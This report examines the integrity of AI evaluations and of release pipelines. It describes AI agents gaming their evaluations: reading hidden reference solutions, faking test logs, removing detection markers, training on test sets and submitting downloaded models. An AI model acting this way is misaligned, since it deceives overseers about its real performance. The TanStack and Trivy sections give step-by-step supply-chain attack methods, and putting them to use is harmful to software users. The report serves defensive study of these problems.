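Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) used their system, EvoTrainer, to train a nine-billion-parameter model to repair software. The model scored 30.19% on the test tasks before this training, and the first trained version appeared to reach 48.80%. An audit of its tool use then found unusual commands that read the version history of the code under repair, which contained the reference solutions. After the researchers removed access to that history, the score was 31.04%, a gain of less than one percentage point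 rather than almost 19.

In this case, the scoring code was intact, so its digest would have matched the approved one. A second evaluator that copied the same environment could have produced a similarly inflated score. The result was therefore a flawed evaluation rather than a false pass, by the definition used here. A record of the model's actions during the test exposed the problem. For a model that uses tools, the "raw outputs" in a provenance record should include every command, because the final answers alone would not have revealed the problem.

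Accepting the false score would also have affected later releases. The best legitimate version reached 38.16%, well below the false score of 48.80%, so a gate that required each new version to match the previous one's score would have held back every genuine improvement. Chen, Shi and colleagues argue that a process guided only by scores would have promoted the invalid version. This is plausible, but they did not run such a process on the contaminated result.

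In an earlier case, the evaluated system changed the information that the scorer received. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a 2025 experiment with a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of versions. The agent sometimes faked logs of tests it had never run. The developers wrote a scoring function to detect this behaviour, using markers that recorded real tool use, and asked the agent to improve its score. Some versions removed the markers despite explicit instructions not to, and one of them received a perfect score without solving the problem.

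Sakana AI says it caught this because the system keeps a traceable lineage of every code change, which showed that the agent had edited the code that produced the markers. A digest of the detection function alone would not have revealed the edit, because that function had not changed. The developers had also hidden the function from the agent. They found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agent could see the function, but hiding it did not prevent every case.

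An agent's transcript would not fully replace these records. *BenchShield* (2026), which describes a monitoring layer for agent evaluations, explains that transcripts omit details such as which files the environment made available, how the grader assembled its inputs and where the score came from. The layer records these events where the evaluation infrastructure controls them.

Some benchmarks use another model to search the records of a run for cheating. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses an inspection agent that reads the logs, the history of saved changes and the edits to evaluation code after each run. The agent was developed on planted examples of cheating, so it may be less reliable on unfamiliar methods. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compares three detection methods on programming tasks: a model as judge, extra hidden tests, and a check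 for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. But the agent's own account can mislead a judge that reads it, so Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person decide what to do with the judge's findings.

### From benchmark folders to release pipelines

The 50% tampering rate comes from two small models working in a folder that held both the training and evaluation scripts, where nobody reviewed the edits, so it is not an estimate for a company's release pipeline. A company that separates duties would not give the training agent write access to the evaluator that the gate relies on. The agent might still edit a development copy, but this would not change the signed result.

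The problem persists in more capable models. *CheatBench* (2026) tested nine current agents on tasks with opportunities to cheat. Grok 4.7 cheated most often, at 77.9% overall, and Claude Opus 5.5 least often, at 11.2%. On matched tasks, two earlier models cheated less often than newer ones, even after finding a clue. Telling agents not to cheat reduced cheating but did not end it. These rates depend on the tasks, so they are a better reason to take precautions than a basis for predicting how often agents will cheat on other tasks.

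Hardening the environment seems to help with stronger models too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering functions used in the evaluation. Hardening cut the rate of these exploits by 87.7% without reducing the rate of correct solutions.

*PostTrainBench* (2026) is closer to a release pipeline because its agents train real language models. Each agent receives a base model, a target benchmark, one GPU and ten hours to raise the score. Some agents trained on the test set and others downloaded a model that someone else had tuned, according to *BAITBENCH* (2026), a later benchmark for such shortcuts. *PostTrainBench* forbids both and uses a language model to look for violations. An agent caught doing either receives only the base model's score.

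Neither violation requires changing the evaluator. If an agent submits a downloaded model, the digest can be correct and the score accurate for that file, but the claim that the agent trained it is false. A gate can detect this only from a provenance record of the training run, written by something the agent does not control. A company that relies on an agent to train variant B therefore needs to protect the records of both training and evaluation.

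Separating the grader from the model should be easier in variant B's evaluation than in SplitBench, because the model returns text and the grader does not have to run code that the model wrote. The company could keep the approved prompts and scoring rules on a separate machine, send only the prompts to the model's server, and sign the result with a key that the training agent cannot reach. Any code that comes with the model should run on the model's server, away from the grader. If a judge model scores the answers, interference is still possible because an answer may contain text that the judge mistakes for instructions.

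The hardest case is a change to the evaluator that the company wants. Evaluators need corrections, and an agent may write them, but the agent's own account of a change is a poor basis for approving it. In one arm of the experiment in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), a gate relied on the agent's report about each change and in effect accepted everything, because the agent claimed an improvement every time.

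*Infinity Machine* (2026), a research agent that can write its own evaluators, checks each one in three ways before relying on it. It runs the evaluator on cases with known answers, has an adversarial agent search for exploits, and gives the final result to another agent that never sees the evaluator. The first check could reveal a scoring function that marks known harmful answers as harmless.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of systems that modify themselves, proposes a comparison that would suit a release gate. The company would score the same frozen candidates with the old evaluator, the new evaluator and a protected reference, then examine every decision that changed. This would help a reviewer who receives the edit to variant B's scoring function as a supposed fix for false alarms. On the same stored answers, the old evaluator would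 count about 90 failures and the new one 14, so the reviewer could read the roughly 76 answers whose scores had changed before approving the new digest.

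## Incidents in which compromised pipelines produced valid signatures

Intruders have taken over release pipelines and used them to publish malicious software with valid signatures. The incidents below involve software packages rather than AI models, and in most of them the intruders wanted passwords and keys. But the pipelines resemble the one that released variant B. In each, an automated job produces an output, a signature ties the output to that job, and downstream software accepts the signature.

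### How an attacker published 84 TanStack packages

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software. TanStack's *Postmortem* gives a detailed timeline in UTC.

TanStack uses GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs. One job measures how a proposed change affects the size of the packages, and another releases new versions. Both stored downloaded dependencies in the same cache to save time. The attack went as follows:

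1. At 10:49, the attacker proposed a change to the code. GitHub can hold a newcomer's jobs until a maintainer approves them, but the size job used a trigger that bypasses this approval.
2. At 11:11, the attacker added malicious code to the proposal, and the size job ran it. By 11:29, the job had saved altered dependencies to the cache, under the name that the release job would look for.
3. At 11:31, the attacker replaced the proposal with one that changed no files, closed it and deleted the branch. The altered cache entry remained.
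4. At 19:15 and 19:16, a maintainer merged two legitimate changes. Each started the release job, which loaded the altered dependencies.
5. In each run, the malicious code found a short-lived identity token in the machine's memory. npm accepts this token as proof that a request comes from TanStack's release job. The code used it to publish one malicious version of each package at about 19:20 and another at about 19:26.

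Tests failed in both runs, so GitHub skipped the regular publishing step. The attack still worked because the malicious code sent the packages to npm directly.

Malicious code ran inside TanStack's release job, even though the file that defines the job was the approved version. Comparing the file's digest with the approved digest would therefore have found nothing wrong. TanStack wrote in its summary that the publishing workflow "was not compromised", but GitHub (2026) wrote more accurately in its security advisory that nobody had modified the workflow.

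TanStack had tried to contain the size job with read-only permissions, but GitHub does not apply those permissions to the cache. The cache entry's name came from a hash of the file that lists dependency versions. The attacker changed the stored dependencies but not that file, so the name still matched. Adding more inputs to the hash would probably not have helped, because a job running a stranger's code could still write to the cache.

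*A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* concludes that projects should never use the trigger that started the size job. TanStack has since removed that trigger and switched off the caches, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*.

### An accurate record of a compromised run

*TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) reproduces the provenance record of one malicious package. The record correctly lists TanStack's repository, the main branch, the release workflow, a GitHub-hosted machine and the number of the run, but it does not list the cache entry that the job loaded.

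The package itself had changed much more than its record. Kurmi compared a clean and a malicious version:

| | Clean version | Malicious version |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | TanStack's release job | TanStack's release job |
| Number of files | 101 | 124 |
| Unpacked size | 0.87 MB | 3.2 MB |
| Script of 2.3 MB outside the folders meant for publication | Absent | Present |
| Dependency on code in the attacker's copy of the repository | Absent | Present |

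An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50 in a public issue that described the suspicious dependency and listed 14 of the 42 packages. TanStack had no internal alerts for its own releases. Its postmortem gives the time to detection as 20 minutes, but the postmortem's timeline puts the report about 30 minutes after the first batch and 24 minutes after the second. The postmortem also credits the discovery to Ashish Kurmi of the security company StepSecurity in its summary, but to a researcher with the username carlini in its timeline.

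Both figures count from publication. The attacker had altered the cache almost eight hours before that, and nobody noticed.

### SLSA's build levels and the "Level 3" reports

Kurmi wrote that the malicious packages carried valid "SLSA Build Level 3" provenance, and several other reports used the same description. That would be a serious failure, because Level 3 should prevent tampering during a build. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

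| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A provenance record exists, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the source |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

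According to SLSA's analysis of the TanStack incident, npm's built-in provenance meets Level 2 but not Level 3. The incident involved three things that Level 3 forbids builds to do: plant false entries in another build's cache, obtain the platform's secrets, and influence the environment of a later build.

The correction follows from published definitions and TanStack's own timeline, although SLSA has an interest in defending its highest level. The record that Kurmi reproduces also identifies the builder but has no field for a level, so readers have to find out which level that builder meets. A gate that treats any valid provenance as Level 3 would therefore accept weaker evidence than its policy requires.

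At SLSA Level 2, users have to trust every developer who can influence the build, while at Level 3 they trust the platform. GitHub projects can reach Level 3 by running their builds through a shared workflow that the project's developers do not write. Users then have to trust whoever controls that workflow, according to SLSA.

SLSA Level 3 would have blocked the route through the cache, but it would not have corrected the trigger that let a stranger's code run, which is outside SLSA's scope. Isolation also doesn't show that the source code is harmless. If someone merges malicious code into the main branch, a Level 3 platform will build it as written and sign an accurate record of the build.

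### Packages published by failed runs

SLSA recommends that users check whether a package comes from the builder and repository they expect. This check is useful against impostors, but the malicious TanStack packages would have passed it, as SLSA acknowledges. They would probably also have met a requirement for evidence of code review, because the attacker never changed the main branch.

The final status of the runs was a better clue, because both release runs ended in failure even though npm had received packages from them. Anyone could have discovered this by following the GitHub address in the provenance record, but standard SLSA verification tools do not look up a run's status.

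SLSA suggests that an alert on this mismatch could have shortened the exposure by hours. Judging by the timeline, the alert would have sped up detection by less than that, because outsiders reported the attack within half an hour. Much of the remaining exposure came from delays in removing the files. npm does not let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to ask npm's security team to delete them, which added hours.

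An automatic response could have achieved more. The first run published its batch and ended eight seconds later, at 19:20:47. The second batch followed more than five minutes later. A program that suspended the project's publishing rights after the first mismatch might have stopped half of the malicious versions.

The mismatch existed only because the attacker's code broke the tests. TanStack considers this lucky and expects a more careful attacker could have stayed undetected for hours longer. Variant B's evaluator finishes its run normally, so the run's status would give no warning. A release gate should still reject results from failed runs, because the check takes almost no effort.

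### Ultralytics in 2024 and SolarWinds in 2020

Kurmi calls the TanStack attack the first documented npm worm (malware that spreads by itself) to produce malicious packages with valid attestations. The claim covers only npm worms, so another project's pipeline may have issued valid provenance for malware earlier.

Ultralytics, the company behind the YOLO image-recognition models, had a similar incident in December 2024. An attacker used proposed changes to run code in the company's GitHub jobs and altered a cache that the release job later loaded. The job then published a version with a hidden cryptocurrency miner on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. The attestation was valid and identified the genuine repository and workflow. TanStack was therefore not the first case of its kind, though the Ultralytics incident is consistent with Kurmi's narrower claim because it involved neither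 npm nor a worm.

Users noticed that a version of the Ultralytics package contained code that was missing from the public source. The company removed the version after about 12 hours and released a replacement, but this also contained the attacker's cryptocurrency miner because it came through the same compromised pipeline. Two days later, the attacker used a stolen access token to publish two more malicious versions without going through the pipeline. These had no attestations, so a rule requiring them would have rejected these two versions but accepted the first two.

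The best-known case predates these provenance formats. In 2020, intruders at SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, installed malware on the machine that built its Orion product. When a build started, the malware replaced one source file with a backdoored version, then restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the update with its own certificate and sent it to customers. Nearly 18,000 of them may have installed it.

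This resembles Wheeler's "pop-up" attack. Reviewers who read the stored source code would have found nothing, but a separate system that recorded each file's digest as the compiler read it could have revealed the swap.

The security company FireEye discovered the SolarWinds backdoor in December 2020, more than eight months after the first malicious update. FireEye was investigating a break-in on its own network after noticing an unfamiliar device registered to an employee's account. The clue therefore came from what the intruders did after installation, not from SolarWinds' build records or signature.

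### Trivy, a compromised checking tool

Trivy is an open-source scanner, maintained by Aqua Security, that searches software for known vulnerabilities. It is closer to an evaluator than the other examples because pipelines run it to decide whether software is safe to release.

The attack came in two stages. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), intruders stole a privileged access token from Trivy's GitHub jobs in late February 2026. The team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. According to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), an intruder with a still-valid token could have copied the new credentials as the team created them.

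On 19 March, the intruders used this access to publish a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. They also attacked the add-ons that run or install Trivy in GitHub jobs. Users normally select an add-on's version by a label, such as "0.34.2". The intruders moved 76 of the 77 labels on the main add-on to malicious code, so pipelines that used those labels began running it without any change to their own configuration.

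#### Stolen credentials and unchanged scans

According to Aqua Security, the main add-on's altered script was 204 lines long. Lines 4 to 105 collected passwords and keys, encrypted them and sent them to the intruders. The remaining lines were Trivy's ordinary scanning code, which then ran as usual. The malicious 0.69.4 program also ran the genuine scanner, alongside code that stole credentials.

As Aqua Security describes them, neither payload changed the scan results. A pipeline that used Trivy during the attack would have received the normal output, so this was not a false pass by the definition used here.

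The intruders' code ran in place of the scanner's and could probably have altered the scan output before the pipeline read it. They stole credentials instead, which they could use to attack other projects. Aqua Security reports that the intruders used stolen npm tokens to spread malware to more packages.

A scanner that steals credentials can still lead to a false evaluation result. Suppose the company had scanned variant B's container with the malicious version of the scanner, on the machine that held the evaluator's signing key. The scan would have been accurate, but the intruders could have copied the key and signed any result they liked. Keeping the key on a separate machine that no third-party tool can access would prevent this.

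#### What verified and what did not

Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how intruders used Aqua Security's own credentials to upload malicious containers to Docker Hub, a public container registry. Docker Hub therefore authenticated the uploads, which looked the same as the company's normal activity.

Trivy version 0.69.4 probably had a valid signature. Trivy's documentation tells users to check that a signature comes from the project's release workflow, and the malicious version went through that workflow. GitHub's advisory lists a signature for the malicious container but does not state whether it verified. The commit that started the release shows that the intruders also set the release tool to skip its validation step.

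GitHub's instructions for checking older versions include the time of signing as well as the signature. Version 0.69.2 was signed on 1 March, before the malicious releases of 19 March. The public log makes this comparison possible, but the comparison is reliable only if investigators have dated the attack correctly. The intruders already had access in late February, so if someone found an earlier malicious release, the signing date alone would not clear version 0.69.2.

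The moved labels were easier to recognise as forgeries, at least afterwards. The intruders copied each original commit's author, date and description. Aqua Security lists several signs that gave the copies away:

- GitHub had signed the original commits, but the copies had no signature.
- A commit with a date in 2021 or 2022 followed directly from one made in March 2026.
- Each copy changed a single file, although the original had changed several.

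A pipeline that required signed commits would have rejected these copies, but most users had no such rule. GitHub's website showed an "Immutable" badge beside the malicious versions. The badge means that nobody can change the release anymore, and the intruders may have published these releases to lock in the malicious code.

Users who had selected the main add-on by commit digest instead of by label were mostly safe, except those using digests from before April 2025. They got a clean copy of the main add-on, but that copy fetched the installation add-on by label and could receive the malicious version.

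#### Time to detection and return of the intruders

The Trivy team identified the attack at about 20:38 on 19 March, roughly three hours after it began, but removal took longer. According to GitHub's advisory, the main add-on was exposed for about 12 hours. Docker reports that the intruders moved the "latest" label on Docker Hub back to malicious content early on 20 March, after Aqua Security's first clean-up.

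Two days later they uploaded two more malicious containers, which stayed available for about 10 hours. GitHub had no matching release, so anyone comparing the two sites could have noticed that these versions had no source.

Chainguard's *Secure-by-default* reports that the company's independent build of Trivy 0.69.4 from source contained no malicious code. Chainguard sells such builds, but its account agrees with GitHub's finding that the intruders never added the malicious code to Trivy's main branch.

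### Spread to other projects

The TanStack malware stole credentials from each machine that installed it, looked up the other packages the victim maintained, and published infected versions. According to Kurmi, when it ran in GitHub jobs it could also use a stolen identity token to get a signing certificate from Sigstore and create new provenance records. One compromised pipeline could therefore lead to valid attestations from many others.

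SLSA counts more than 170 affected packages. The Hacker News (2026) lists packages from Mistral AI, which develops language models, and Guardrails AI, whose library checks the inputs and outputs of such models. A company that used this library in its release tests could have installed the malware with it. As with Trivy, the malware was reportedly meant to steal credentials rather than to change the library's results.

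The Hacker News links the TanStack and Trivy attacks to the same group, TeamPCP. A comment in the Trivy malware contains that name. Aqua Security considers this plausible evidence, but possibly a false trail.

Finding an attack is also much faster than establishing its effects. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was one of the companies affected by the TanStack attack. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the company completed its internal investigation on 27 May, 16 days after the malicious packages appeared. The company concluded that the intruders had reached only its GitHub environment, not its customers' production systems, and hired the security company Mandiant for an independent audit.

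### What gave each attack away

| Incident | What verified | What gave it away | Who noticed | Time after the first malicious release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | The company's signature on the update | An unfamiliar device on an employee's account | FireEye, a customer | More than 8 months |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Attestation with the correct repository and workflow | Code in the package that was missing from the source | Users | Removed after about 12 hours |
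| Trivy, March 2026 | Upload credentials, and probably the release signature | The accounts do not specify the first clue; investigators later found forged commits | The Trivy team | About 3 hours |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Attestation with the correct repository, workflow and run | A suspicious dependency in the packages | Outside researchers | About 30 minutes |

None of the accounts of the four cases credits the discovery to a failed signature check. At Ultralytics and TanStack, people discovered the compromise by comparing a package's contents with what it should have contained. The provenance records were more useful later, when investigators used the run numbers to find the jobs that had published the packages.

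Detection times fall with each row of the table, but four incidents are too few to establish a trend. They are also a biased sample, because the table can include only attacks that someone discovered. The TanStack attacker made mistakes that helped researchers, such as breaking the tests and reusing a published script. Quieter attacks would take longer to find and are more likely to be missing from the table.

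Some defences depend on fast detection. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, now delays routine updates until a release is at least three days old. This delay would have protected projects from the TanStack packages if npm deleted them within that time. It would not have helped SolarWinds' customers. A company could also hold a model for three days after it passes evaluation, but the delay would help only if someone used the time to check the evaluation.

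### Differences between packages and evaluation results

These incidents show that attackers have repeatedly caused signing pipelines to certify the wrong thing while the pipelines' records remained accurate. None involved a known false pass for an AI model, and they can't be used to estimate how often this happens to model evaluations.

The half-hour detection at TanStack is probably a poor guide to how long variant B's false pass would go undetected. Security companies automatically examine new npm packages, and anyone can download two versions and compare them. The malicious packages were almost four times their normal size and contained a script that did not belong. Variant B's signed result would go to a single gate inside the company. It has the same fields as a genuine result, and its only error is a count of 14 instead of about 90.

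## What records working pipelines keep

An investigator who suspects variant B's result can use only the records the company's pipeline already keeps. Researchers have examined such records in public projects where nobody suspected an attack, and most of the gaps they found look like oversights. A compromise could hide in these gaps, but they are not evidence of how often compromises occur.

### How DVC decides what to rerun

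Data Version Control (DVC) is an open-source tool that runs the steps of a machine learning project and tracks their files. Developers describe each step, called a stage, in a file named `dvc.yaml`, which lists the stage's command, parameters, the files it depends on and the files it produces. An evaluation stage might depend on the model and the test data and produce a file of scores.

According to DVC's *repro* documentation page, the tool saves hashes of these dependencies and outputs in a second file, `dvc.lock`. When a developer reproduces the pipeline, DVC checks for changes, reruns the affected stages and skips the rest.

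In a small example from the documentation, one stage extracts the numbers from a text file and a second stage counts them with a script called `process.py`. When a developer adds a line to the script, DVC skips the first stage and reruns the second. It reruns the second only because the developer had declared `process.py` as a dependency; otherwise, it would have skipped both stages and kept the old count.

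DVC advises developers to write code that reads only declared files, but many projects don't follow this advice.

### Stale results in 714 public pipelines

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, whose strict gate released a candidate with an undeclared input, measured how often such omissions lead to stale evidence. In October 2026 they collected 3,524 public projects that seemed to use DVC. After they removed copies and projects with fewer than two stages or too little history, 714 pipelines remained, with 38,083 commits in total. For each commit, they worked out which stages DVC would have rerun.

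They then used a program that reads each stage's code without running it to find the dependencies that developers had left out:

1. The program finds the script that the stage's command starts.
2. It follows the script's imports to other files in the project, then the imports of those files, and so on.
3. It adds any configuration files that this code mentions by name.
4. At each commit, it checks whether any of these files changed. It ignores edits to comments and formatting, and counts a changed setting only if the code mentions that setting.

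The researchers counted a stale reuse when a relevant file changed but DVC would still have reused the stage's old result. The program misses files whose names the code computes at run time, so the true rate may be higher. It can also flag harmless changes, because a script may import a file without using the part that changed.

DVC's rule reused 83.4% of stage results. In 3.3% of commits (95% interval 2.4% to 4.5%), at least one reused result was stale. This happened at least once in 218 pipelines (31%). Incomplete declarations were far more common than stale results. In the latest version of each project, 54% of the stages that run a Python script had undeclared local code. Most of these omissions are usually harmless because the undeclared file rarely changes without a declared one changing too.

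Evaluation stages had the highest rate:

| Type of stage | Reused results that were stale | Share of all stale reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 4.9% | 29% |
| Training | 2.8% | 18% |
| Data preparation | 2.0% | 32% |
| Other | 1.7% | 21% |

The researchers sorted stages by words in their names and commands, such as "test", "score" or "report", so the evaluation group may include stages that no release decision would use. Stages that record metrics or plots in DVC had stale reuse in 0.9% of commits, but this can't be compared directly with the 4.9% because it is a share of commits.

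To check the program, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 40 randomly chosen events by hand. The undeclared dependency was real in 36 of them. The change plausibly altered the stage's output in 14 of those 36 and was harmless in the other 22. If the same proportion holds throughout, about 1.2% of commits reused a result that a new run would probably have changed.

In one of the 14 events, someone had rewritten the system prompt (a model's standing instructions) for AI agents under test. If variant B's evaluation stage did not declare its system prompt, the company could make a similar change and still reuse an earlier pass.

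These rates may not apply to companies. Public DVC projects include coursework and personal experiments, and few commits are release candidates. Only 22 of the 714 projects had five or more stars on GitHub, a rough sign of wider interest. Their rate was 3.0%, but the interval runs from 0.6% to 10.3%.

### Adding the missing dependencies

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla compared several rules for deciding what to rerun:

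| Rule | Stages rerun | Commits with stale reuse | Commits with stale reuse, counting environment files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVC's own rule | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| DVC's rule plus imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| DVC's rule plus imported code and environment files | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Rerun everything after an undeclared file changes | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Adding imported code works well because undeclared code caused 88% of the flagged commits. Configuration files caused the other 12%, so the share of commits flagged falls from 3.3% to about 0.4%. The pipelines rerun only 1.8 percentage points more of their stages.

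The drop to 0.4% partly follows from the method. The researchers used the same import analysis to find stale results and to supply the missing dependencies, so the new rule was bound to remove the code-related events. Both figures omit any stale results caused by dependencies that the analysis missed.

A change to an environment file, such as a list of library versions, could affect any stage, but a program that only reads the project's code cannot determine whether it does. The 13.2% therefore includes many changes that may have been harmless.

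Missing declarations also weaken the record available to investigators. Suppose someone edits a scoring module that variant B's evaluation stage imports but does not declare. The next evaluation uses the altered module, but `dvc.lock` contains no hash of it. The project's version history would show the edit if the attacker committed it, but neither record would show a change made only to the copy on the evaluation machine.

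A strict gate doesn't help here. When the researchers ran their prototype on the same project histories, it released all 1,237 commits in which they had found stale reuse.

### The Cook County valuation model

The Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois uses a DVC pipeline to estimate home values for property tax, and publishes the code. One stage evaluates the estimates by comparing them with sale prices. The resulting statistics show whether the office values similar homes alike, and whether it treats cheap and expensive homes equally.

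On 24 January 2024, a developer changed one word in the evaluation script, replacing the function `pmin`, which returns the smaller of two values, with `pmax`, which returns the larger. The line was meant to handle estimates of zero or less, but the old version compared every estimate with 1 and kept the smaller value. If the model valued a home at $270,000 and it sold for $300,000, the ratio of estimate to sale price should have been 0.9, but the script calculated it as 1 to 300,000. The corrected line keeps the $270,000 estimate and raises only estimates below 1.

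The pipeline's `dvc.yaml` listed the data, parameters and outputs of each stage, but not the scripts. After the correction, the standard DVC command would therefore have skipped the evaluation and kept the old statistics. A gate that checked the declared dependencies would have accepted those statistics. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla do not show that the office relied on outdated statistics, and its staff could have forced a new run.

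In August 2024, the maintainers added the scripts to the declared dependencies. The researchers found stale reuse in 83 of the 264 commits before this fix and in none of the 141 commits after it. The maintainers had found the problem themselves, which gives the method some independent support.

### Why investigators could not rerun most stages

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also tried to rerun flagged stages to see whether the output really changed. They chose 40 events from the 124 that looked easiest to reproduce, with all data in the project and no need for network access or a GPU. They planned to run each stage twice on the version before the change and once on the version after it.

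| Result | Events |
|---|---|
| All three runs finished, and the first two agreed | 3 |
| The two runs on the earlier version gave different outputs | 4 |
| The stage ran before the change but failed after it | 1 |
| A required file or software package was missing | 10 |
| The required packages could not be installed | 6 |
| The code failed with another error | 11 |
| The code needed the network, produced no output or could not be exported | 5 |

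The output changed in one of the three usable events. In that event, a developer had added 13 input features to an undeclared configuration file in a project that predicts which customers will leave, so DVC would have kept the old data table. The output stayed the same in the other two. Three events are too few to estimate how often stale reuse changes a result.

The failures are more informative for later investigations. If the company discovered variant B's false pass after six months, it might no longer be able to run the evaluator as it was. Neither a failed rerun nor a different output would be evidence of tampering, because ordinary projects also fail to rerun, and four of these stages gave two different outputs from the same version. The company therefore needs to save the model's answers, the test data and the container image when it runs the evaluation, so that investigators can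 rescore the original answers even if they can't generate them again.

### What an audit of agent leaderboards could establish

Published benchmark scores often come with even less evidence. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) ranks AI agents on tasks such as coding, web navigation and customer service. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin et al., 2026) examines nine HAL configurations, each of which pairs a benchmark with particular agent software. It checks three routes by which answers could have reached the agent, and rates a route closed only if there is complete evidence that nothing could have got through.

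| Route | Open | Partly open | Closed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answers were available when developers trained the model | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent could look up the answers during the test | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The evaluation software leaked tasks or answers, for example into prompts | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

None of the 27 ratings was "closed", partly because the strict rule counted a missing record as unknown even if the route was blocked. An open route shows only that a leak was possible.

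Yang and colleagues confirmed leaks in four configurations, all through the evaluation software. Three affected the current versions of AssistantBench, SciCode and TAU-bench Airline, and one affected an earlier version of USACO. These are flawed evaluations rather than false passes, because an honest run of the same software would leak the same information.

The auditors could neither confirm nor rule out a leak in four other configurations. For example, HAL's records list 29 visits by one agent to copies of the GAIA benchmark, but the audit covered a different agent, and the auditors had no record of its actions. They found no leak in the material they checked for the ninth configuration, ScienceAgentBench.

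The evidence was also hard to interpret. Before discussing their ratings, the two auditors agreed in only four of the nine configurations on whether and where a leak had occurred.

The team then tested whether a model's behaviour could supply the missing information. They gave GPT-4.1 descriptions of software bugs and asked which files the repair had changed. Its first three guesses included a correct file for 71% of benchmark tasks and 61% of similar non-benchmark tasks from the same projects. The higher benchmark score could be a sign of memorised answers, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3 to +23 percentage points, so the test is inconclusive.

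An attacker who slipped answers into an evaluation could benefit from the same lack of records. Complete logs of each run, including prompts and tool use, would let an auditor settle many of these cases.

### How many public models have signatures

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) covers a sample of model projects on Hugging Face, the most popular public site for sharing models. In 2023, developers signed about 1,240 of the 2.02 million commits to these projects, and Hugging Face marked only 296 of the signatures as valid. The researchers could not find out why the others failed, because the site does not publish its users' keys. On Maven Central, a registry for Java packages that requires signatures, developers signed 97.1% of files that year, though not all of those signatures were valid.

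The count is old and covers signatures on commits, not the OMS signatures that developers can now put on whole models. More recent counts are scarce. The page for modelvet, a small tool that checks Hugging Face models, calls OMS signatures "essentially unadopted" on the site but gives no figures.

Adoption is higher where the site signs models itself, as NVIDIA does for its NGC Catalog. OpenSSF, the foundation behind the OMS format, describes a prototype with Google's model site Kaggle that signs models automatically during upload. But a signature protects users only if their software checks it. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), signature checks are still enforced manually when servers download models.

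Information about how developers made a model is also patchy. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers 1.92 million Hugging Face models. Of these, 29.6% have a tag for the model they were built from, and 7.1% have one for a training dataset. Some models were not built from an earlier model, so not all of the other 70.4% are missing a tag they should have.

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a tool to turn public information about 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, into bills of materials, which are structured lists of each model's components and documentation. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Datasets appeared in about 39% of the lists, compared with 7.1% in the other study, probably in part because more popular models have better documentation.

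Even that score may be too high, because every list received full marks for required fields such as a format version and a serial number, while the average for the model's own documentation was 19.5%. The researchers generated the lists themselves, so the results do not show how many developers publish or sign one.

### Compressed copies of signed models

Many people run a compressed copy of a model, with each weight stored in fewer bits so that the copy fits on an ordinary computer. Someone other than the original developer often makes this copy. It has a different digest from the original, so neither the developer's signature nor an evaluation of the original covers it. The publisher can sign the copy, but that signature doesn't show that the copy came from the original weights. To check that, someone has to repeat the compression and compare the files.

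Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed model copies on Hugging Face. None recorded everything needed to repeat the compression exactly. The file format has no field for the software environment, so the files alone could not have held all this information, and they also read the accompanying descriptions. Nineteen named the release of the compression program, but none gave the full environment.

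Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four collections. Using only the inputs that the publisher had disclosed, they obtained one exact match. They then supplied the number format for each part of the model and a compiler setting that affects how the program rounds numbers, both of which were missing from the disclosed inputs. With these details, seven of the eight files matched on standard x86 processors.

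The researchers had to use the publisher's original file of statistics about which weights matter most, which the compression program takes as an input. The publisher had made this file by running the model on a sample text. When the researchers repeated this step with the same text, they got slightly different statistics, which changed 141 of the 335 parts of the compressed model. A company that evaluates compressed candidates should therefore keep such intermediate files and record their digests, even if it still has everything used to make them.

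### A model that helped to debug its own evaluation

Some weaknesses become public only because a developer discloses them. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure that evaluated the same model. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, in a section called "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", and acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities".

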